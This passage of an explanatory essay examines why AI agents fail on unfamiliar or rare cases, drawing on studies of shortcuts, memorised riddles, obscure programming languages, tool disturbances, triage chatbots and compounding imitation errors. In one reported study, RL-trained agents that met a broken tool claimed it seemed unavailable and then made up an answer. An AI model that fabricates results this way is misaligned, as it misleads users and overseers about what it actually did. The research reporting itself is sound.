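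The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and only one way of writing it. It also assumes that the training data contains no errors and that each question comes up as often in use as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher when the data is noisy, the wording varies or the questions change. The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated, meaning that δ is small, where δ is the difference between how often the training data and the model's output contain responses that the model rates above a certain probability. Pretraining tends to make δ small, but later training may not keep it small. A system that looks up answers in a database, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know, makes none of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from saying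 they don't know, because nine of the ten benchmarks they reviewed mark every answer either right or wrong, so a guess can only help.

Few refund decisions depend on arbitrary facts of this kind. One example is the address where a particular supplier wants faulty kettles sent, but the agent can look that up. The shop's rules follow patterns, and an agent that has learned the right pattern can apply it to cases it has never seen.

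### Rules that agree only on the training data

If every customer in the training data paid by card, the card rule and the form-of-payment rule have the same loss and get the same score on any held-out test from the same data. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The data and the training objective do not determine which of several rules the model learns. The card rule is a shortcut, a rule that works only because of some regularity in the training data. An agent that had learned the card rule would fail on all 100 voucher requests a day, on every attempt, and those would make up nearly all of its 105 daily failures on unfamiliar requests.

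Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, observed models switching between such rules during pretraining. They tested saved copies of OLMo3, an open model, on prompts that list a few solved problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3, and then ask for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the count answers 4. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so the measures developers usually watch would not have revealed the change.

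The same copy often followed the shallow pattern on one set of problems and did the real task on another, so this was not a general loss of ability. Larger models followed the shallow patterns less often. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general rules compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevails. Some of the difference between copies seems to persist after further training. They took one copy that had done consistently well on their tests and another that had done badly, and trained both further on mathematics. The better copy then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 29.8% for the other. However, they picked the two copies for their contrast, so most pairs would probably differ less.

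Finished models take shortcuts too. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) took textbook problems about the atmosphere and changed one condition in each so that the usual method no longer applied. They calculated beforehand the wrong number that the usual method would produce. On the clearest of these changed problems, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly that number. Among changed problems whose original version the model could solve, the failure rate ranged from 36% for weak configurations to 3% for strong ones.

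In the same study, no configuration did significantly worse when Ran and colleagues changed only the numbers in a problem or only its wording. These new versions were just as absent from the training data as the traps were, so novelty did little harm as long as the usual method still worked.

### The pull toward familiar answers

A model can also have the right rule available and still give the wrong answer because another answer is more common. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct output is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. In one test, GPT-4 decoded messages written in ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

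The frequency of the task mattered as well. Ciphers that shift letters by 13 places are over 100 times as common online as those that shift them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher. From the 12-place cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but almost entirely unlike the message.

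We can picture the effect as prior odds outweighing evidence. Suppose that, after prompts of a certain kind, the familiar answer was 100 times as common in training as the unusual one. If the details of a new prompt favor the unusual answer by 20 to 1, the familiar answer still leads by 5 to 1. The unusual answer leads only if the details favor it by more than 100 to 1. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem along these lines, in which the more frequent association prevails. But its main version assumes that the prompt's details do not shift the balance between the two answers at all, so it does not explain why a model would underuse them, which is a large part of the question. An extension allows for evidence of limited strength.

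Training a model to reason before it answers makes its accuracy depend less on how common the task or output is, but doesn't remove the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely. On rare variants of common tasks, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order, o1 did about as well as on the common variants. But it did worse on the rare variants when the tasks were harder, for instance when all the words to be sorted began with the letter *i*.

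Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, turned famous puzzles into trivial ones. One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same color, and the answer is no. The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and turn maroon. Across 97 puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.8% on the originals and 62.9% on the easy versions, while OpenAI's o3 scored 87.6% and 74.2%.

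For 64 of the easy puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting, with football fans instead of chameleons. All nine models they tested did better on these. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%, though o3's gain is only about three puzzles. The football version is presumably no more common in training data than the altered chameleon version, so the models do worse on the altered puzzle because it resembles the famous one.

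In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to memorization of particular riddles. They collected 30 from the internet, such as one about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether it could continue the text. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. None of the models had an extended reasoning mode switched on, so these figures may overstate the problem for models that reason at length.

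*PHANTOM RECALL* by Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found similar errors on variants of logic puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found them on an altered version of the Monty Hall game show problem, where several models recommended switching doors even though the change had made that the wrong choice.

Everyday questions can have the same structure. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports that Gemini and DeepSeek advised a user to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, which would leave the car at home. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 questions of this type, and error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model. The 69 questions about paperwork for refunds, rebates and warranties included 38 that at least one of the four models got wrong. In one of those 38, a payroll office scans receipts, and a toll agency needs the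 original receipt before it will pay a refund. The right answer is to give payroll a copy, but a model chose to give payroll the original.

Researchers don't yet know whether training frequency causes these errors in current models. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues described one of two similar scientists and added a fact that ruled out the other. In all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, models picked the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the more famous of the two. If raw frequency drove the errors, they should have done so more often. Hu and colleagues suspect that narrower associations, between a person and a particular award or institution, cause the errors, but they could not count these associations without access to the training data. They found that the errors did not come mainly from ignorance. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both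 underlying facts right, when asked about them separately, in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist.

These experiments suggest that the rare cases most at risk are those that closely resemble common ones. A plainly worded request to refund a mug, with the voucher mentioned only in the order record, may be riskier than a rambling message about an unheard-of product. A monitor that measures only how unusual the text looks would tend to flag the rambling message and pass the refund request.

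### Failures that thin data does not explain

Agents also fail on familiar tasks when they are difficult. Malek and colleagues asked models to evaluate logical formulas built from "and", "or", "not" and similar operations, choosing among four options. When the formulas were nested up to four levels deep, o1 was right at least 98% of the time. At up to twelve levels, its accuracy fell to between 35% and 43%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The operations were the same throughout, so Malek and colleagues attribute much of the decline to accumulating small errors and to models losing track of intermediate results. But deeply nested formulas are probably also rare in training text, so unfamiliarity may contribute.

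A related test, which asked models to negate formulas, addressed unfamiliarity more directly by varying the variable names. Malek and colleagues report that models always did best with single letters, as in logic textbooks, and worst with random 20-character strings. Their own figures don't fully support this, since at eight levels Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% with letters and 95% with random strings.

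Some failures have nothing to do with the model's knowledge or skill. Two customers, one honest and one lying, might send identical messages about a broken vase. If the agent has no other information, it will get one of them wrong, however many such messages its training data contained. Wrong answer keys are sometimes common and can also produce clusters of failures. Ran and colleagues found defects in 19 of the 67 question templates behind an earlier benchmark in atmospheric science. Removing them raised the accuracy of calculated answers by 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Errors in the training data can cause failures even where the data is densest. A popular misconception appears in many documents, and Kalai and colleagues note that base models may repeat it.

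The explanation must also account for models succeeding where training data is thin. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested whether rare words make models worse at grammar. Each test item is a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. White and Arase built the same 67 types of contrast from common words and from very rare ones, which are typically over 100 times less frequent. One sentence with rare words is "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself." The models gave the sentences steadily lower probabilities as the words became rarer, but accuracy, which was 76–79% with common words, dropped by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points across seven base models.

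The pattern of losses fits the argument about arbitrary facts. Models held steady where a general rule determines the answer, such as agreement between "these" and a plural noun. They did worse where the answer depends on a particular word, such as whether a verb can be made passive or whether a noun refers to a woman. No rule supplies that information, so a model has to learn it from whatever examples of the word it has seen.

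A product name that never appeared in training should therefore cause the refund agent little trouble if the ordinary return rules cover the product. The voucher is riskier because it looks like any other payment but has its own rule.

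## Do agents in tests and in service fail more on unfamiliar cases?

The best comparison would be between familiar and unfamiliar tasks of equal difficulty, but these are hard to find because situations that are rare in training data are often difficult for other reasons too. Some researchers have therefore kept the tasks the same and changed the training. Outsiders can't control the tasks or change the training of a commercial system in service, and they usually have to guess what its training data contained.

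### Programming languages with little public code

EsoLang-Bench, a benchmark by Sharma and Chopra, poses the same problems in different programming languages. The best models scored perfectly in Python and very badly in five obscure languages. Python has over 300 times as many public projects as any of the five. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands for working along a row of memory cells, and Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from a few abstract functions, and Shakespeare programs are written as stage plays. The models received each language's documentation, and in one set-up they could also see what their program had done wrong and revise it for up to five rounds. Even so, almost every problem they solved in these languages was from the easiest of four levels.

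If unfamiliarity causes failure, we would expect the gap between Python and the other languages. But among the five obscure languages, scores don't rise with the amount of public code. Befunge-98, with 86 projects on GitHub, had the best score, and Whitespace, with 125, had the worst.

The types of error don't follow the languages' scarcity either. When GPT-5.4 had no examples or feedback, most of its programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were valid code, though many computed the wrong thing. In the other three languages, including Whitespace, 70–100% of its attempts failed before the program could start. Sharma and Chopra interpret this to mean that the model knows the grammar of scarce languages but not how to use it, and hasn't learned the grammar of very scarce ones. But by their own counts, Whitespace is less scarce than Befunge-98.

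Sharma and Chopra also argue that difficulty alone can't explain the collapse, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and even some open problems in mathematics. Those results show that models can do difficult things, but programming in Brainfuck could still be difficult for them in some other way. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a causal claim would need a different experiment, in which researchers invent a small language, match its complexity to that of a known one, and vary how much of it a model sees in training.

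A follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gives a reason to doubt that scarcity was the main obstacle. It tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run code any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. The table compares GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, in the two studies and adds two weaker agents from the second.

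| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, first study (best method) | GPT-5.4 as agent | Sonnet 4.6 as agent | GPT-5.4 mini as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 15.0% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% | 13.8% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70.0% | 21.3% |

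GPT-5.4 went from solving none of the Whitespace problems to solving all of them, although it had presumably seen the same amount of Whitespace code in training both times. In the first study, models often put visible characters, such as an introduction in English, into programs that were not allowed to contain any. An agent that can run its program discovers the mistake and tries again. Brainfuck, which has by far the most public code of the four, was the hardest or joint hardest language for five of the six agents.

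The best agents handled Brainfuck problems by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Python lets the agent name memory cells and reuse working routines instead of tracking every position itself. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29 and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27.

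Advice to use the method did little for weaker agents. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice. It solved 64 when it also received a small library of helper code that contained no solutions. The weakest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, went only from 4 to 7. So an agent's performance on unfamiliar work depends partly on whether it can turn that work into something familiar.

An agent's results on familiar work may give no hint of this. On the Python repairs in SWE-bench Verified, all six scored between 73.0% and 79.6%. On the obscure languages their averages ran from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest average, was less than two points behind GPT-5.4, which had the highest, on the Python repairs. (Other mainstream coding tests separated the six more widely, by 33 and 44 points.)

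Results on new games have also changed quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game environments in which an agent has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. One common failure was mistaking an environment for a different game from the training data, which resembles the pull toward familiar answers in altered riddles. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. We can't tell from the scores alone whether newer models handle unfamiliar games better or whether games of this kind have become familiar to them.

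### Same disturbance, different training

Lv and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to use tools to answer questions about places and do simple calculations. Then they changed the queries, the tools or the tools' replies in ways not found in the training examples.

The table shows four of the harder disturbances. In the first, a tool keeps its familiar name, but its description now forbids using it. In the second, a tool returns a notice that it is obsolete and the name of a replacement. In the third, the agent has to call two tools in the opposite order from the one it learned. The figures for these three are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with undisturbed tasks. In the last column, a tool that the task requires has broken down and has no substitute, so the agent should decline,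 and the figure is how often it did.

| Training | Forbidden tool | Replaced tool | Reversed order | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Undisturbed examples | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| 30% disturbed examples | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Training on undisturbed examples made the model more vulnerable to disturbances. Part of this may be arithmetic, because a model that does better on ordinary tasks can lose more when they are disturbed. But that doesn't explain the drop in the refusal rate from 12.2% to almost nothing, because the refusal rate isn't calculated as a difference between two scores.

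The last row is stronger evidence, because the tests were the same and only the training examples changed. Lv and colleagues generated the added disturbances without using the particular variations in the test, and added each kind separately. Training on examples of fatal errors alone raised correct refusals to 99.2% but left losses of 32 to 39 points in the other three columns. Training on examples of unexpected replies alone cut the loss on replaced tools to 3.2 points but left correct refusals at 1.7%. Each kind of failure therefore depended mostly on whether training had covered situations like it. Adding examples should not have helped so much if the disturbances had been too difficult for a model of this size.

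Agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error from a reward, coped better with misleading tool names and with replies that told them what to do. But they also did badly when the order of tools was reversed, and they seldom refused impossible tasks. After a fatal error, they often wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that they had learned to always give an answer because every training task had a solution.

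Some changes did almost no harm under either kind of training, such as renaming a field from "arguments" to "args" or having a tool return a table instead of its usual format. These changes were as new to the agents as the ones that made them fail. As with the altered science problems in the previous section, unfamiliar changes did the most harm when they made the learned procedure wrong.

The experiment tested one small model on simple tasks in an artificial environment, so we can't use its results to estimate how often a commercial agent would fail. But it shows that gaps in training can cause clustered failures even when the tasks are within the model's ability.

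### Moving trained agents to new environments

A refund agent might also have to work in an environment entirely unlike those it trained in. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested them in four others. The five environments were WebShop (a simulated online store), SearchQA (questions that need a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

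The most striking failure was on WebShop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list, which WebShop does not provide in the same way. That dependence can't be the full explanation, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36.

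Training in one environment usually helped in others, improving scores in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and new environment. Training on SearchQA, for example, raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, probably because both environments reward well-chosen search terms. But the average gain in new environments was small, at 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with 51 and 41 points in the training environment.

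Failures can therefore cluster on unfamiliar work without the agent getting worse at it. Suppose an earlier version of the refund agent failed on 10% of familiar requests and 21% of unfamiliar ones. Of its 1,055 failures a day, 105 would be on unfamiliar requests, or about 10%. Further training cuts the failure rate on familiar requests to 1% but leaves the rate on unfamiliar ones unchanged. The agent now fails 200 times a day, and 105 of those failures, more than half, are on unfamiliar requests.

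Xi and colleagues also tested difficulty separately, dividing each environment's tasks into easy and hard according to how well the larger model did before training. Training on WebShop's easy tasks alone raised that model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in other environments changed its overall WebShop score by at most about 18 points in either direction. So skills transferred much more easily from easy to hard tasks within WebShop than from other environments to WebShop. But the environments differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, which gives an agent new to it little to learn from.

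In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found much less favorable transfer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in WebShop, ALFWorld, the simulated science laboratory SciWorld, or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Success in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 pairings. For example, training one version of the model on Sokoban reduced its success on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%.

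The models' starting points may explain much of the disagreement with Xi and colleagues. Liu's models had already received some training in several of the environments later treated as new, so they had skills to lose when they trained elsewhere. Xi's models began without that training.

Liu and colleagues prepared one version of the model with examples from three environments, but not from Sokoban, and gave another version only brief training on WebShop. They then trained both on WebShop and tested them on the remaining tasks. On ALFWorld, which the examples had covered, the better-prepared version lost 22% of its initial success rate and the other lost 58%. On Sokoban, the better-prepared version lost 36% (from 14.1% to 9.0%), while the other gained 2% (from 12.5% to 12.8%). Both versions faced the same Sokoban puzzles, so the puzzles' difficulty can't explain the difference, although both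 success rates were low.

Surface similarity between environments was a poor predictor of which skills would survive training. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms described in text, but training on ALFWorld reduced success on SciWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on the abstract Sokoban puzzles reduced it only to 13.0%. Liu and colleagues found that training environments with longer descriptions and longer tasks tended to preserve skills better, but they call this evidence indicative because they tested only four environments. They then added irrelevant text to the descriptions during training, such as a monitor in the kitchen showing a shopping page. Average success in other environments rose by a relative 6% to 43%, though it often stayed below the model's level before training.

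An operator who judges familiarity by how much a request looks like the training data could therefore be misled. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct measure, perplexity, which is how hard a model finds a text to predict. A perplexity of 6 means the text is as hard to predict as a choice among six equally likely options. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, text from ALFWorld and WebShop had perplexities of about 6 and 12. Raw boards from two puzzle games had perplexities above 160, although each square could hold only six or seven different symbols.

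The Sokoban boards were unfamiliar to the model, and its failures on them became more clustered as it trained. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its success rate on single attempts rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the share of puzzles it failed on all eight attempts also rose, from 52.7% to 66.0%. Chen and colleagues found no such increase on ALFWorld or WebShop.

Plain descriptions with the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals were added to make the boards more familiar. They reduced perplexity to below 20 and raised the trained model's single-attempt success on Sokoban from 25.6% to 52.7%. Similar descriptions improved results in 11 of 12 combinations of small model and game, with a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban as the exception. Although the puzzles themselves did not change, this is not a clean test of unfamiliarity, because the descriptions also made the task easier by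 giving the model positions it would otherwise have to work out.

### Emergencies in a health chatbot

Tests of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, seem at first to show failures at the edge in a widely used product. In these tests it gives advice and doesn't act through tools, so it is an agent only in a loose sense. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, varying factors such as the patient's race, barriers to care and whether somebody played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once.

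Across the 960 responses, accuracy was lowest at the two ends of the urgency scale, at 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. These cases were not necessarily unfamiliar, since a common illness can be an emergency.

The chatbot missed emergencies that were well-known conditions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that only four of the 60 vignettes had the emergency department as the sole correct answer. Two described severe asthma, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The 52% failure rate comes from 33 wrong answers among the 64 versions of these four vignettes. Another 24 vignettes had the emergency department as one of two acceptable answers, so they don't count toward that rate. The chatbot did well in textbook emergencies such as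 stroke and severe allergic reactions, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution.

Asthma and ketoacidosis are also textbook conditions, but their early stages can look less alarming. Ashwin Ramaswamy, the lead author, describes the difficult cases as ones in which the danger is not immediately obvious. Nobody has counted how often such descriptions appear in the chatbot's training data, so these cases may be difficult without being unfamiliar.

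The limits of the urgency scale may account for some of the pattern. An error on an emergency can only make the advice less urgent, and an error on a home-care case can only make it more urgent. A chatbot that tends to choose middling answers will therefore do worst at both ends, however familiar the cases are. For example, one that always recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours would miss all four clear emergencies but be right on all 24 vignettes that accept either of the two most urgent answers. Random slips of one level would instead produce fewer errors at the ends, because half of the slips there would fall outside the scale.

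The answer format also had a large effect. The original prompt required a letter from A to D, ruled out clarifying questions and limited the chatbot to the information in the message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes through six other models, since ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. On the four clear emergencies, the models gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original prompt. This rose to 50% when the vignettes were in a patient's own style and the models answered freely, but was 21% when the style was the same and a letter was required.

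Every free answer counted as a failure told the patient to see a doctor the same day. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free answers into letters, and they put this advice in the 24–48 hour category. Many free answers also gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check, such as going to hospital if a reading was above a certain level. In a real conversation the patient could reply, but the test ended after one message.

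In another experiment, which used the researchers' own asthma case, some models did much better when they could write freely than when they had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 multiple-choice responses and in all 25 free responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. So the format can raise or lower the measured failure rate, depending on the case and the model.

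The failures on the original prompt clustered strongly, but not in a way that points to unfamiliarity. The six models produced 48 responses to the four emergencies, and all eight failures were on the asthma vignette that left out test results. If the eight failures had been spread at random over the 48 responses, the chance of all of them landing on one vignette would be about 5 in a million. In the data that Ramaswamy and colleagues released, ChatGPT Health got the basic version of that vignette right and failed on the asthma vignette that included test results.

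Experiments on smaller models suggest that some triage failures arise when a model chooses its answer, after it has processed the case. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined activity inside three open models as they read the vignettes. A simple classifier could usually identify from that activity which vignettes allowed for emergency care, both when the model had to answer with a letter and when it could write freely. Just before the model produced its letter, this information was weaker, and the features the researchers had linked to medicine were inactive.

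Ramaswamy describes a similar response from ChatGPT Health, which mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. We would not expect a model that had never encountered such a case to pick out the relevant signs. We can't tell from the small models what happens inside ChatGPT Health, though, and answering freely made only one of the three more accurate.

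### Driverless cars in rare conditions

Waymo's driverless cars have a good average safety record but have had trouble in unusual conditions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The article also reports that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

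Waymo said the incident caused no collisions or injuries. An event like that would not affect the injury-crash rate, however many cars were involved. Several cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which looks more like clustered failure than random error, but a handful of cars on one road is too few to establish a rate.

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 put many Waymo cars into the same rare condition at once. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and some of the cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the staff fell behind on a surge of these requests, and some cars waited in the road.

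The cars could usually handle a dark traffic light, and much of the trouble arose because many needed help at once. The refund agent's operator could face the same problem. Suppose the agent passes 500 unfamiliar requests a day to staff who can deal with 30 an hour. If the requests are spread over the whole day, about 21 arrive each hour and the staff keep up. If a website fault sends all 500 within a few minutes, the last customer waits nearly 17 hours.

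The cars may have had trouble because their training data contained few blackouts and few closed freeways, but nobody outside Waymo can check the data. Drivers seldom meet such conditions, but they may not have been rare in training, because Waymo also trains its software in simulation, where engineers can make a rare event as common as they like.

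## How does an agent's own earlier mistake lead to more mistakes?

An agent can also create unfamiliar conditions for itself. Suppose a customer makes a routine request to return a lamp, and the refund agent mistakenly refunds a kettle from the same order. The database now shows a refund for an item the customer kept and none for the item that came back. If the agent learned by copying skilled staff, its training data contains many lamp refunds but very few orders in this state, because skilled staff seldom make that mistake. The agent must therefore choose its next step in an unfamiliar situation.

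Researchers ran into this problem in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the usual theory assumes test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. That assumption fails for a system that acts, because its actions help determine its later inputs.

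### Mistakes that grow with the square of task length

Suppose an agent learns a task of *T* steps from an expert's demonstrations, and it makes mistakes in a share ε of the situations the expert would reach. A mistake is any action that differs from the expert's. The chance that the agent makes its first mistake at a particular step is at most its error rate at that step on the expert's path. Summed over all *T* steps, the chance that it ever leaves the path is at most ε*T*. After that, the demonstrations guarantee nothing about the agent's behavior, and at worst it gets every remaining step wrong, for a total of at most *T* mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most ε*T* × *T* = ε*T*². If the agent kept its error rate of ε after a mistake, the expected number would be ε*T*.

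Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, because in some problems the cost does grow with the square of *T*. But an agent that recovers from its mistakes will stay well below this upper limit.

Suppose the refund agent takes 10 steps to handle each familiar request, the chance of a first mistake is 0.1% at each step, and one mistake is enough to fail the request. That gives the 1% failure rate from the earlier example. The table shows the results for a day's 9,500 familiar requests if each takes 10 steps and if each takes 20.

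| Steps per request | Failed requests | Mistakes if the error rate stays at 0.1% | Mistakes if every later step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 95 | about 520 |
| 20 | 188 | 190 | about 1,980 |

Doubling the number of steps doubles the mistakes without compounding and nearly quadruples them with it. The number of failed requests is the same either way, because the first mistake already makes the request fail. Compounding makes each failure worse, for instance when an agent that has made one wrong payment then sends a wrong email and makes a second wrong payment. If the agent could still correct a mistake before the request closed, compounding would also increase the number of failed requests, because an agent that keeps making mistakes rarely recovers.

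These mistakes cluster within runs, and the operator may not find them by looking for unusual requests. The lamp request, for example, looks familiar if requests are sorted by the customer's first message.

### Training on the agent's own mistakes

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help much, because the expert still makes few mistakes to recover from. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which first trains the agent on the expert's demonstrations. The agent then attempts the task itself, and the expert records the right action for each situation the agent reached. The program adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the agent on all the data collected so far, and repeats the process. For the refund agent, an experienced employee would review the agent's own runs, including the one with the kettle, and mark the correct next step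 at every point.

How much this helps depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. Suppose the agent now errs in a share ε of the situations it reaches itself, and a single mistake adds at most *u* to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most *u*ε*T*. If the expert can repair a mistake in a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows only in proportion to *T*. If nobody can undo a mistake, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before. For example, a refund paid to a stranger's account may be unrecoverable, however well the agent has learned what to do next.

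Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. An agent trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because most of them were very similar. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the agent stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

An agent learned to play a version of *Super Mario Bros.* from demonstrations by a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The agent often got stuck right up against obstacles, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations. Agents trained on their own runs learned to get free.

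The gain from DAgger was much smaller in a test of reading handwritten words letter by letter, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The system's previous guess was only a small part of its next input, so mistakes had less opportunity to compound. By contrast, a language-model agent receives its whole history at every step, including its mistakes.

### Models that follow their own errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether errors in that history cause further errors. Language models were given a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance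 of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

Part of the decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored only whether the model changed its previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not automatically make the new answer wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than on the first turn because of the conversation's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

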